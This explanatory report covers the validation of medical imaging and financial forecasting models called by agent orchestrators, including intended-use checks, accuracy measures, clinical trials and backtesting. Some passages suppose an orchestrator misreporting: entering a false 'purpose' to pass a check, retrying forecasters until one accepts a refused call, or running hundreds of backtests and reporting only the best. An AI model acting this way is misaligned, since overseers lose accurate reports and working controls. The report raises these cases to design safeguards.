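Suppose an orchestrator sends a child's chest X-ray to a classifier that its developers tested only on adults. The task, file type and user are unchanged, and the model returns a probability as usual. But an infant's thymus, a gland in the chest that shrinks with age, can look like a mass to a reader used to adults. The model may still do well on children, but the adult study isn't evidence that it does. The ages in the test data are a better guide to what the study covers than the legal category of "adult", because lungs don't change abruptly at 18. If the youngest patients tested were 40, using the model on a 19-year-old would also need justification.

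Whether a screenshot sent in place of the original file falls within the intended use depends on the type of scan. Google's sample code for MedGemma loads a chest X-ray as an ordinary picture file, so the format alone doesn't put a call outside the intended use. A CT screenshot, however, can lose detail that the model would normally receive. CT scanners record how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays in Hounsfield units, on which water is 0 and air about −1,000. MedGemma 1.5's preparation code turns these values into three colour channels. One covers −1,024 to 1,024, and another covers only 0 to 80, where fresh bleeding in the brain shows up. A screenshot of the wide range has 256 shades for 2,048 units, which leaves only about ten shades between 0 and 80, and no later processing can restore the lost detail. Even for an X-ray, a screenshot usually lacks the patient's age and may include an arrow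 that a radiologist drew at the finding.

The volatility forecaster shows that a validation result can stop applying when only the decision changes. The fund approved the model for risk reports, and an agent now uses it to size trades in the same shares. Suppose two holdings both have an actual daily volatility of 1%, and the model forecasts 0.8% for one and 1.2% for the other. In a risk report, one figure is slightly too low and the other is too high by the same amount. With a risk budget of $100,000 for each holding, the sizing rule buys $12.5 million of the first and about $8.3 million of the second, so 60% of the money spent on the two goes into the holding whose risk the model underestimated. A backtest, which compares past forecasts with what then happened, would normally count both errors equally. A test for trade sizing has to give underestimates more weight, because the sizing rule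 does.

A newly listed share is harder to classify, because forecasting unfamiliar series is just what a foundation model is for. Fifteen closing prices give fourteen returns. If returns are independent and follow a normal distribution, the standard error of a volatility estimate from n returns is roughly

σ / √[2(n − 1)],

which is about 20% of the true volatility for 14 returns and 4.5% for 250. Real returns have more extreme days than a normal distribution, so both figures are optimistic. A foundation model can add what it learned from other series, but somebody has to show that this helps with new listings. Long-established shares can't supply that evidence, however many of them the test includes.

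### How an orchestrator changes the use unnoticed

Before agent platforms, using the risk model for trading would probably have taken a software project, and someone might have asked whether the approval covered that use. An orchestrator can now use the model for trading in response to one sentence from a trader. The request contains a share, a history and a horizon, as it did for the risk report. The model version is also the same, and the call looks normal in the log.

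The orchestrator chooses a tool by its description, and the person who writes that description may not have a validation study in mind. In March 2026 Google Research added an agent skill to the TimesFM project, a file of instructions that serves as a tool description. In *TimesFM Forecasting*, Young recommends the model for "ANY univariate time series", meaning any single series of measurements, and gives stock prices and patients' vital signs as examples. A mandatory check can block the model if the computer has too little memory, but it doesn't cover the forecast's intended use. The description includes every univariate series, so no study could validate the model for all the uses it recommends.

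Two other descriptions of TimesFM would lead an orchestrator to route requests differently. The skills.sh description, *TimesFM Forecasting*, tells agents not to use the model for generic business forecasting. K-Dense AI's *TimesFM Forecasting* (2026) includes the licence terms and, because of those terms, keeps version 2.5 as the default. The same request for a sales forecast could therefore reach TimesFM on one platform and not on another.

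Descriptions can also contain errors. Young's file describes the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile as a 90% interval in one place and, correctly, as an 80% interval elsewhere. An orchestrator using the wrong figure would put the chance of a day falling outside the range at 10%, when the model implies 20%.

### Checks that refuse a call

A safer design puts the limits in code between the orchestrator and the model. The code compares each call with the conditions of the validation study and returns an error if they don't match. Much of the information needed for this check is already available. Medical images normally come in DICOM format, whose header has fields for the patient's age, the type of scan and the view. A price history has dates, which the code can count.

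| Call | Check that would refuse it | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Child's film | The patient's age is within the range tested | A child whose record has the wrong birth date |
| Screenshot | The file has its original header and full range of values | A screenshot that other software has saved as DICOM |
| Trade sizing | The access key belongs to the risk-report program | A trading agent that copies the figure from the finished report |
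| New listing | The history covers at least 250 trading days | An old company that merged with a larger one last week |

Model documentation gives developers only some of the information they need for such checks. Google Research's *TimesFM Forecasting*, another copy of Young's file, states that the model accepts as little as one data point, but its closing checklist requires at least 32. The checklist is also meant for use after the forecast, although a program could count the points beforehand. The Radiological Society of North America publishes model cards with separate fields for intended and excluded uses. Its *Chest Radiography Foundation Model (as studied for bias)* lists "detection and diagnosis" as intended and "decision support" as excluded. A program can read those fields, but it can't determine from an image path whether a call is for diagnosis or decision support.

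Purpose is the hardest part of intended use to check. A required "purpose" field does little good if the orchestrator fills it in, because a language model can enter "risk report" whatever the real purpose is. Separate access keys for each program are better, but they control only which programs can call the model, not where its forecasts go afterwards. The program that sizes trades therefore needs its own rule to reject any forecast that nobody has approved for trading.

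Checks also miss differences that nobody wrote down. A film can pass on age, view and file type and still come from a scanner with a new noise filter. A change in how common a disease is won't show up in any single file. Tighter limits catch more of these cases but also block more calls that would have produced good results, and a hospital whose records often lack an age could be unable to use the tool for many of its patients.

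The platform also needs a rule for handling refusals. If the orchestrator treats "patient outside the tested age range" as "no pneumothorax found", the check puts a child at greater risk while waiting. The film should keep its place in the queue, with a visible note that no model has analysed it. At the fund, a refused forecast should leave the position unchanged and alert a person. The orchestrator shouldn't be allowed to try other forecasters until one accepts the call.

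## Validating a medical imaging model

A check that refuses films from patients outside the tested age range is useful only if somebody has thoroughly tested the model within that range. The evidence for an imaging model usually builds up in stages. Developers first run the model alone on stored images and compare its answers with a reference standard, which is the best available account of what each patient had. They or others repeat this at hospitals that supplied no training data (external validation) and break the results down by patient group. In a reader study, several clinicians read the same cases with and without the model. In silent running, the model processes a live clinic's images while nobody acts on its output. A prospective trial then measures what happens to patients when clinicians act on that output.

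### The reference standard

For cancer, the usual reference standard is a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines tissue under a microscope. But doctors take biopsies only from patients with suspicious findings, so a study that relied on biopsies alone would not count the cancers that everyone missed. Researchers therefore also follow patients with normal results for a year or more to see who develops cancer. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of 26 studies, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) required tissue results for the cancers and at least 12 months without cancer for everyone else.

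Long follow-up doesn't work for a pneumothorax, which may heal within weeks. A CT scan taken within hours would settle most cases, but few patients have one, and those who do tend to be sicker. Researchers often use an expert panel instead. One public test set of 500 chest X-ray studies from Stanford Hospital takes its labels from the majority vote of five radiologists. A panel corrects individual mistakes, but all five radiologists look at the same X-rays, so they can't label a tumour that the X-rays don't show.

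The cheapest way to label images is to have software search old radiology reports for the names of diseases. When a disease is rare, even a low rate of wrong labels can badly distort a test's results. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a pneumothorax. The software labels all 100 correctly but also labels 2% of the other 9,900 as having one, which adds 198 false cases. A perfect model would flag only the 100 real cases, so its measured sensitivity would be 100 out of 298, or 34%.

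### Accuracy measures

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag. Both depend on the threshold for flagging a patient. Lowering it catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms.

The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) as the threshold falls. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't measure calibration, such as whether a score of 0.22 means a 22% chance of disease. Ciurescu and colleagues also warn that AUC includes thresholds that no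 screening programme would use, and that two systems with the same AUC can perform very differently at the threshold a programme uses.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is easy to misread when a condition is rare. If 1% of patients have the condition, a model that calls every film normal is 99% accurate but misses every patient who has it.

Several of Google's headline results for MedGemma 1.5 are accuracies. Golden and Mahvar report that average accuracy across disease findings on CT rose from 58% in the previous version to 61%. The MRI score rose from 51% to 65%, beating Gemini 3 Pro's, and the score for comparing chest X-rays taken at different times rose from 61% to 66%. The largest gain on X-rays was in locating parts of the anatomy, where the score rose from 3% to 38%. This score is the area shared by the model's box and the correct box, divided by the total area the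 two cover.

These results are good evidence that the new version is better than the old one, but they are much less useful to a hospital, because an accuracy of 61% doesn't show how many of the errors were missed disease and how many were false alarms. The CT and MRI figures also come from internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't rerun. Golden and Mahvar themselves describe these abilities as early and imperfect.

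### Prevalence and the meaning of an alarm

Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are true. It depends on prevalence, the share of tested patients who have the condition:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

The table applies this to a pneumothorax classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| Per 10,000 patients | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 20% |
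|---|---|---|
| Patients with a pneumothorax | 100 | 2,000 |
| True alarms | 90 | 1,800 |
| False alarms | 990 | 800 |
| Positive predictive value | 8.3% | 69.2% |
| Missed cases | 10 | 200 |
| Share of negative answers that are wrong | 0.1% | 2.7% |

Suppose a hospital tests the classifier on all its chest films, of which 1% show a pneumothorax, and then connects it to an agent platform. The platform's orchestrator reads the doctors' requests and calls the classifier only for patients with sudden chest pain or breathlessness, 20% of whom have a pneumothorax. Positive results are now far more likely to be correct, and staff may conclude that the platform has improved the model. But negative results are wrong about 24 times as often as before. If the software moves every patient with a negative result to the back of the queue, these errors matter more than the improvement in positive results.

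The table assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay at 90%, but selection tends to change them too, because it alters the mix of mild disease, severe disease and other conditions among the patients. Breathless patients without a pneumothorax often have emphysema, whose large air pockets can look like a pneumothorax. If specificity in this group were 70%, only 43% of alarms would be true. Sensitivity can also fall. If the orchestrator has another tool handle the obvious cases first, the classifier receives mostly small pneumothoraces, which are harder to see.

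A hospital could avoid this by specifying in code which films go to the classifier. If the orchestrator selects them instead, the hospital needs to measure the classifier's accuracy on a sample of the films the orchestrator sends, and repeat this when the orchestrator's instructions change.

### New sites, subgroups and shortcuts

Mammography has the largest body of external tests. Ciurescu and colleagues pooled 14 studies of AI reading mammograms on its own, covering 1.2 million examinations, and found an average AUC of 0.890. The average is well established, but they estimate that a new study of the same kind could find an AUC anywhere from 0.731 to 0.960. One algorithm in the review had an AUC of 0.903 on Swedish women and 0.858 on American women. On average, AI performed no better in later studies than in earlier ones. Ciurescu and colleagues conclude that a mammography programme can't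 rely on the average and has to test the AI on its own patients.

One of their studies compared several systems, and their first draft used the best system's AUC of 0.956. They replaced it with the median system's 0.922, because the best of several results is partly luck. A hospital that tests ten applications on its own data and buys the top scorer should likewise expect it to score somewhat lower afterwards.

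Measuring a model's performance in each subgroup takes far more cases than measuring it overall. If a model finds 180 of 200 pneumothoraces, its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 93%. Hospitals use portable machines for patients who are too ill to leave their beds. If only 20 of the 200 cases came from these machines and the model found 18, its estimated sensitivity for this group is also 90%, but the estimate is much less certain, with an interval of about 70% to 97%.

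Some subgroups are not recorded in the file header. In a classic example involving an older kind of network, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) examined a pneumothorax classifier on a public set of X-rays in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Many of the patients with a pneumothorax already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the air out. The classifier's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. It had apparently learned to look for the tube. This is called shortcut learning, in which a model relies on something that accompanies the disease in the training data instead of the disease itself. If such a model ordered a reading queue, it would move treated patients forward and miss untreated ones.

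Later classifiers have the same weakness. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that models for X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images used signs of patients' age, sex or race as shortcuts. Training that suppressed these shortcuts narrowed the gaps between groups on data like the training data, but often failed to do so at new hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, still lists shortcut learning among the characteristic errors of such systems. Vision-language models learn from the same kinds of images and reports, so there is little reason to expect scale alone to fix the problem. A tester can look for a suspected shortcut by scoring cases with and without it separately, or by masking the tube in the image to see whether the score drops.

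### Reader studies and silent running

In the usual reader study, each clinician reads every case twice, some weeks apart, once with the model's output and once without, so each reader serves as their own comparison. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a mammography study in which AI raised readers' sensitivity from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79%. Reading time hardly changed, at 146 seconds without AI and 149 with it.

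The readers' specificity is much lower than in real screening, where it can exceed 98%. Fewer than one woman in a hundred at a screening visit has breast cancer, so researchers add cancer cases to reader studies to keep them to a manageable size. Readers know this, and that no patient will suffer from a false alarm, which probably makes them quicker to call a film suspicious. Some of the difference may also come from how each study defines a positive reading.

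The artificial setting can also make the model look better relative to radiologists. Across the reader studies in *ESR Essentials*, AI alone had a pooled AUC of 0.87 on standard digital mammograms, against 0.81 for radiologists. When researchers instead used radiologists' original readings of consecutive screening patients for the comparison, AI and radiologists performed about equally well. A claim that a model outperforms radiologists therefore depends heavily on whether the radiologists were reading scans as part of their normal work.

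Silent running tests the model on the normal mix of patients. *ESR Essentials* concerns breast imaging, but a chest X-ray study gives a good example of this stage. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester ran a commercial model in the background on 13,802 consecutive films requested by family doctors. To decide which of the 124 kinds of abnormality the model reports should make a film urgent, the team compared how often each one appeared in these films and in those of 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer, then had clinicians review the list. The chosen settings gave a sensitivity of 95.9%, an estimated specificity of 79.1% and a negative predictive value (the share of negative answers that are right) of 99.95%.

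Those three figures imply a prevalence of about 1%. At that prevalence, only about 4% of the urgent flags would be lung cancer, although some of the rest would be other diseases that also need prompt attention. The sensitivity is probably optimistic, because the cancer group included only patients whose X-rays showed a visible abnormality. Still, before the model affected any patient's place in the queue, the trusts learned roughly how many X-rays it would flag. Silent running can't show whether faster flags lead to faster treatment, because nobody acts on them.

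### Randomised trials

The LungIMPACT randomised trial of chest X-ray prioritisation has tested that directly. It ran at five English trusts from July 2023 to December 2024 and used version 4.0 of Qure.ai's qXR, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis*. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* explains that the researchers randomised weekdays, rather than patients, to AI triage or routine care. On AI days, the software sent X-rays showing possible lung cancer for immediate reporting.

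The median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34, but University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* reports no significant reduction in the time to diagnosis. Referral rates, time to treatment and cancer stage were also similar. The median wait for a CT scan was 53 days in both groups, according to ReachMD's *AI Chest X-Ray Prioritization Did Not Shorten Lung Cancer Pathway* (2026). The 13 hours saved are about 1% of 53 days, and the later waits could easily cancel out that gain.

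*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concluded that hospitals should not use AI to prioritise chest X-rays for patients referred by family doctors. This conclusion may not hold for a pneumothorax, where a few hours can matter and treatment can start at once. But the paper gives a serious reason not to treat shorter reporting times, such as those SimonMed recorded, as proof that patients benefit.

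The strongest favourable evidence comes from mammography. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screen and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report these results:

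| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sánchez summarises an earlier analysis of the same trial, in which screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. The reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

The trial described in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* established that screening with AI was non-inferior to screening without it on interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, and the ratio of the rates with and without AI was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, which stays below that limit. The trial did not establish the 12% reduction that the university announced, because the interval includes everything from a large fall to a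 modest rise.

The higher sensitivity may partly reflect overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have harmed the woman. The Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* reports that screening found 338 of 420 cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the standard group. The AI group therefore had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the groups were alike at the start, most of the extra cancers had no counterpart in the standard group within two years. Many would presumably have appeared later, and finding them early may help. Others might have been overdiagnosed, and such cancers also raise the measured sensitivity. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

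MASAI's counts also show that when few people have a disease, even a very good test can produce more false alarms than true ones. About 0.8% of the women in the AI group had cancer. Specificity was 98.5%, but roughly 790 healthy women still had a false alarm, so about 30% of the alarms were true.

The trial used a fixed workflow in which the program Transpara, version 1.7, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, two read those that scored 10, and the software marked suspicious areas for them. No general orchestrator chose the images, interpreted the score or decided whom to recall, so the trial is evidence for this arrangement and not for an agent that decides when to call the same program. The trial was also limited to one country, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists, according to The Straits Times' *AI screening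 helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*.

Evidence from other screening programmes is similar but weaker. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a non-randomised German study of 463,094 women, which found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, with almost the same number of recalls. Ciurescu and colleagues pooled five non-randomised studies, including this one, and found 22% more cancers with AI. Three randomised or paired trials gave an increase of 13%, with an interval that included no increase. Ciurescu and colleagues point out that non-randomised studies would be expected to show larger effects if the groups had differed from the start.

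A much larger trial began in England on 23 November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

Sánchez cites an older trial of an autonomous system in 900 people with diabetes. The system detected diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, with 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, and no specialist checked its readings on the spot. Prospective testing can therefore justify autonomous use, at least for one disease and a fixed kind of input.

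### Why generated reports are harder to validate

Unlike a classifier, which gives an answer for every condition on its list, a report-writing model may mention only some conditions, and it can get the details of each finding wrong. In *Chest X-ray Report Generation through Fine-Grained Label Learning*, Syeda-Mahmood, Wong and colleagues (2020) criticised automated reports for failing to describe the side, location and severity of findings accurately. If a report describes a large pneumothorax on the right as a small one on the left, the model has detected the condition, but the report could still lead a doctor to treat the wrong lung.

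Omissions are difficult to count. If a draft doesn't mention a nodule, the model may have found none or may not have checked for one. The radiologist's reference report has gaps too, because radiologists leave out findings that seem irrelevant to the patient's problem. When the model adds a finding that the reference lacks, someone has to check the image to learn whether the finding is real. Some unsupported claims can be caught without the image, such as a draft calling a nodule "unchanged since March" when the model received no earlier image.

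Automatic scoring avoids this work by comparing texts. ROUGE-L, a common score, is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. If the reference sentence is "There is a small right pneumothorax", the candidate "There is no right pneumothorax" scores 0.73 out of 1 because it shares four words in order, even though it contradicts the finding. A fair paraphrase, "Air in the right pleural space, small", scores 0.15.

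Golden and Mahvar use ROUGE-L to evaluate MedGemma 1.5's descriptions of pathology slides. The model scored 0.49, against 0.02 for the previous version and 0.498 for PolyPath, a model built for the task. MedGemma's wording now resembles that of the reference texts about as closely as PolyPath's does, but ROUGE-L doesn't measure how often either model gets the diagnosis wrong.

RadGraph F1 is a better score for X-ray reports because it extracts and compares the clinical terms and the relations between them, but its results rarely allow a fair ranking. In the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), the first MedGemma scores 29.5 out of 100 and Microsoft's MAIRA-2 scores 34.6. But MAIRA-2 wrote only the findings, while MedGemma also wrote the impression, the radiologist's summary of what they mean. The test sets may also differ, according to the report. RadGraph also depends on the style of the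 reports it was trained on. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024) explains that when Google tested an earlier model on X-rays from India, the score could not handle the format of the Indian reports, so the team had clinicians rate the drafts by their likely effect on patient care.

Tests of MedVersa, a general model for medical images published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, also relied heavily on human judgement. In the preprint, *MedVersa* (2024), radiologists judged its reports to be as good as or better than human ones in 71% of cases overall. It did especially well on normal studies, with a figure of 95%. The journal version gives different figures. If half the studies were normal and both percentages measured the same thing, the rate for abnormal studies would be about 47%. A hospital needs a separate figure for abnormal studies because those patients are the ones a bad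 report can harm.

MedVersa also contains a small orchestrator, a language model that decides whether to answer directly or use a built-in module to locate findings or outline organs. Its developers trained the language model and modules together and tested them as one system, so the test results cover that choice. Those results wouldn't cover a general agent that called MedVersa with its own instructions and rewrote the reply.

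Two companies announced in 2026 that report-drafting products had received a breakthrough device designation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The designation gives a company priority review of its product and more contact with FDA staff. The company still has to obtain clearance before it can sell the product for that use.

Mosaic Clinical Technologies (2026) announced the FDA breakthrough device designation for Cognita Chest X-Ray in March. The company says that radiologists using the product in its internal validation detected 16% to 65% more of certain findings and worked 18% more efficiently, according to AuntMinnie's *Cognita CXR AI secures U.S. FDA breakthrough device designation*. The detection figures are hard to interpret without the baseline sensitivity, since a 65% relative increase could mean a rise from 20% to 33% or from 55% to 91%. They also leave out false alarms,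 which would increase along with detections if radiologists flagged possible findings more readily.

Aidoc's First Read followed in June. Hall (2026) reports that the company acknowledges the risk of errors and of clinicians relying too readily on a draft, and keeps final approval with the radiologist. The product should cover more than 100 specified findings, but Aidoc declined to give Healthcare Dive the full list because First Read is not yet on the market. Buyers will need that list to test for omissions. Without it, a radiologist who sees no rib fracture in the draft can't tell whether the model covers rib fractures. An orchestrator that receives only the text also can't check the image.

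## Validating a financial forecasting model

A forecasting model usually has a reference standard. The next day's closing price shows how far off a forecast was, without a biopsy or a panel of experts. But chance affects daily prices so much that a worthless model can look skilful for years, and anyone who tests a model on past prices already knows roughly how those prices moved.

### Returns, volatility and loss limits

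A model may forecast an asset's return, its volatility, or a loss threshold such as value at risk. Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a stated share of days, usually 1%. Forecasting one of these well is poor evidence that a model can forecast the others.

Returns are by far the hardest to forecast. If enough traders could tell that a share would rise tomorrow, they would buy it today, and the price would rise today instead. Most of what remains is the market's response to news that nobody has yet. Noguer i Alonso and Franklin (2026), in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, express the limit as a ceiling on R², the share of variation that a forecast explains:

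highest possible R² = variance of the predictable part of the return / total variance of the return.

For daily returns on heavily traded shares, this ceiling is very low, and published R² values on unseen data are typically below 1%. If returns follow a normal distribution, an R² of 1% means that past data provide less than a hundredth as much information about the next return as seeing the result of a coin toss provides about the toss.

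Volatility is easier to forecast than returns because turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days. Trading doesn't remove this pattern the way it removes patterns in returns, because a trader who expects turbulence tomorrow still doesn't know whether to buy or sell the share. Brini (2026), in *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, found that in 40 American stocks the correlation between one day's variance and the next day's averaged 0.60, compared with 0.10 for days 22 trading days apart. Across 50 assets, a standard volatility model's forecasts explained about 52% of the variation in volatility one day ahead, 29% five days ahead and only 6% 22 days ahead. A fund will therefore get a weak forecast from any model if it needs the volatility on a particular day next month.

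Volatility also has no published true value. Researchers estimate it by adding up squared returns over short intervals, usually of five minutes:

realised variance on day t = Σ (return in interval i)².

The square root of this sum is the realised volatility. It is a good measurement but, like a panel's majority vote on an X-ray, it has some error.

### Testing in time order

A hospital can test an imaging model on a random sample of its patients, but a random sample of trading days is a bad test of a forecasting model, because the model would have trained on days that came after the ones in the test. Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, avoided this with an expanding window. They trained a model on returns from 1990 to 2000 and tested it on 2001, then trained on 1990 to 2001 and tested on 2002, and so on up to 2023. Brini used a rolling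 window, refitting each conventional model every day on the latest 1,000 days, so old data dropped out.

A test also needs a simple benchmark. For returns, the usual one is a forecast of zero every day. Out-of-sample R² compares a model with it on data the model did not train on:

R² = 1 − Σ (r − r̂)² / Σ r²,

where r is the actual return, r̂ is the forecast, and the sums run over every share and day in the test. A perfect model scores 100% and a model that always forecasts zero scores 0%. A model with larger squared errors than that has a negative score, which can be as low as its errors are large.

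For volatility, the standard benchmark is the heterogeneous autoregressive model, or HAR. It needs only three averages of past volatility and four fitted numbers:

forecast = b₀ + b₁ × (latest day) + b₂ × (average of the past week) + b₃ × (average of the past month).

Log-HAR applies the same formula to the logarithm of volatility. A foundation model with 200 million parameters is worth running only if it beats one of these baselines.

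Trades based on a return forecast have to earn more than they cost. Trading costs of 0.2% of a portfolio's value per day add up to about 50% over a year of 252 trading days, and few strategies earn that much.

The number of strategies tried also matters. Suppose a developer tests 100 worthless strategies, each at the usual 5% significance level. On average five will pass, and if the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is over 99%. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of strategies, so each must pass at 0.05%. Brini used the model confidence set, a more refined method that keeps every model that is not statistically distinguishable from the best one.

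All such corrections depend on a complete count of the failed backtests. An orchestrator can run hundreds of backtests in an afternoon and mention only the best in its answer. The platform should therefore log every backtest and attach the count to the result.

### Look-ahead bias

A backtest has look-ahead bias if it uses information that nobody had on the date of the forecast. For example, a developer might use accounts that a company corrected later, or test on today's largest companies, which leaves out those that failed. Rahimikia and colleagues kept shares that had left the stock exchange, and assumed a final return of −30% where none was recorded. Brini's 40 stocks all have complete data from 2015 to January 2026, so the sample excludes companies that left the exchange during that period. This probably matters less for comparing models than it would for estimating profit.

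The bias can also enter through a decision that looks harmless, such as trading against a model's forecasts after seeing that they lose money. Given only five days of history, Amazon's foundation model Chronos ranked American shares so badly that a portfolio built on its forecasts lost about 31% a year before costs. Rahimikia and colleagues think it projected recent moves forward, even though daily returns tend to reverse. Trading against the forecasts would have made money, but the researchers did not count that as a success because only someone who had seen the results would have known to do it.

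A pretrained model can carry look-ahead bias in its weights. For example, a model released in 2024 may have been pretrained on share prices up to 2023. In a backtest on March 2020, the developer gives it prices only up to the day before each forecast, but the model may already have learned from the crash that followed. Rahimikia and colleagues warn that public models may have had this advantage in their test, because they used the same fixed version of each model for all 23 years. For a clean comparison, they trained new versions from scratch for every test year. Computing for the study's foundation models took about 50,000 hours on graphics processors, more than most funds would use for a check.

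Brini tried a less demanding check based on the date when each model's weights file last changed, since a model can't have learned from later data. If earlier exposure to the test period had helped a model, its forecasts should get worse after that date relative to those of four conventional models that use only the latest 1,000 days. Brini ran 27 tests, covering nine foundation models at three horizons, and found no significant change in any of them. But for TimesFM 2.5, Brini had only 83 trading days of data after that date, so the check could easily have missed a moderate effect.

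The cleanest test is to save forecasts as the model issues them and compare them with the eventual outcomes, which is the financial version of silent running. On an agent platform, a backtest also has to start after the orchestrator's training ended. Otherwise, the orchestrator could pick shares whose strong performance was in its training data.

### Two tests of return forecasts

Noguer i Alonso and Franklin asked whether a pretrained foundation model is a better choice than a neural network trained on one share's own history. They compared six foundation models with five such networks on Apple, Amazon, Google, JPMorgan and Meta. Each model received 512 past returns and forecast the next 20 trading days. They calculated returns in two ways for each of the five shares, which made ten tasks.

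A pretrained model had the smallest average error in eight of the ten tasks, and a network called iTransformer had the smallest in the other two, both for Meta. The two ways of calculating a daily return give nearly the same number, so the ten tasks provide little more evidence than five would. The gains over a forecast of zero were also tiny, about 0.1% of the error. Only two were statistically significant: Chronos on Amazon and Salesforce's Moirai 2.0 on Google. Testing all 110 combinations of eleven models and ten tasks at the 5% level would produce about five significant results by chance. Noguer i Alonso and Franklin recommend the pretrained models to save development work when data are scarce, and do not claim that they offer reliable trading profits.

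Rahimikia and colleagues ran a much larger test, first published in November 2025 and revised a year later. Their data covered daily returns above the risk-free interest rate in 94 countries and regions from 1990 to 2023. The main test had 18 million one-day-ahead forecasts for about 10,000 American shares. They used foundation models in three ways: as released (zero-shot), after further training on financial returns (fine-tuned), and trained from scratch on financial returns alone. The main benchmark was CatBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees.

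Economic value was measured with a portfolio that each day bought the tenth of shares with the highest forecast returns and sold short the tenth with the lowest. Selling short means selling borrowed shares to profit if the price falls. The Sharpe ratio is the portfolio's annual return divided by the standard deviation of that return. The table shows results before trading costs for models that received 512 days of history.

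| Model | Out-of-sample R² | Direction correct | Annual return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | −0.03% | 51.2% | 47.0% | 6.39 |
| Chronos, trained from scratch | −0.59% | 51.4% | 36.8% | 5.42 |
| Chronos, as released | −1.37% | 51.0% | 20.2% | 2.92 |
| TimesFM 2, as released | −2.80% | 49.8% | −1.5% | −0.18 |
| Chronos, fine-tuned | −1.89% | 50.3% | −0.9% | −0.32 |

No model in the table, including CatBoost, beat a forecast of zero on R². The 46-million-parameter Chronos trained from scratch did better than the released version, which has 710 million parameters, so the type of training data seems to matter more here than size. Fine-tuning with the settings the models' developers recommend made the portfolio worse, although fine-tuning is the usual remedy for a general model that does badly on a new task. Other settings might do better.

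The two studies can both be right about pretrained models because they used different benchmarks. Noguer i Alonso and Franklin compared the models with networks trained on only one share's history, whereas the other study compared them with CatBoost, which was trained on thousands of shares. A supplier can make almost any forecasting model look good by choosing a weak enough benchmark.

A Sharpe ratio above 6 should arouse suspicion, since investors usually consider a ratio above 1 good. Most of the profit here came from small companies, whose shares are expensive to trade and hard to borrow. CatBoost's ratio was 12.69 among the smallest quarter of companies and 0.16 among the largest quarter. When Rahimikia and colleagues deducted 0.2% of the portfolio's value a day for costs, CatBoost's ratio fell from 6.39 to −0.47. That deduction is somewhat harsh because it charges for shares the portfolio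 kept as well as those it traded. With lower charges that depended on company size, CatBoost's ratio was 0.16, and the best foundation model, a small version of TimesFM trained from scratch, reached 0.71.

Results also varied widely between countries, as mammography results do between screening programmes. A CatBoost model trained on global data had a ratio before costs of 5.90 in Germany and 0.29 in South Korea, so a fund that trades Korean shares needs to test its model on Korean data.

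### How a poor forecast can still rank assets

Suppose three shares return +1%, 0% and −1% tomorrow, and a model forecasts +10%, 0% and −10%. The forecasts are off by 9, 0 and 9 percentage points, so out-of-sample R² is 1 − (81 + 0 + 81)/(1 + 0 + 1) = −80, or −8,000%. But the model ranks the shares correctly, so a trader who buys the first and sells the third short earns the same return as they would with a perfect forecast.

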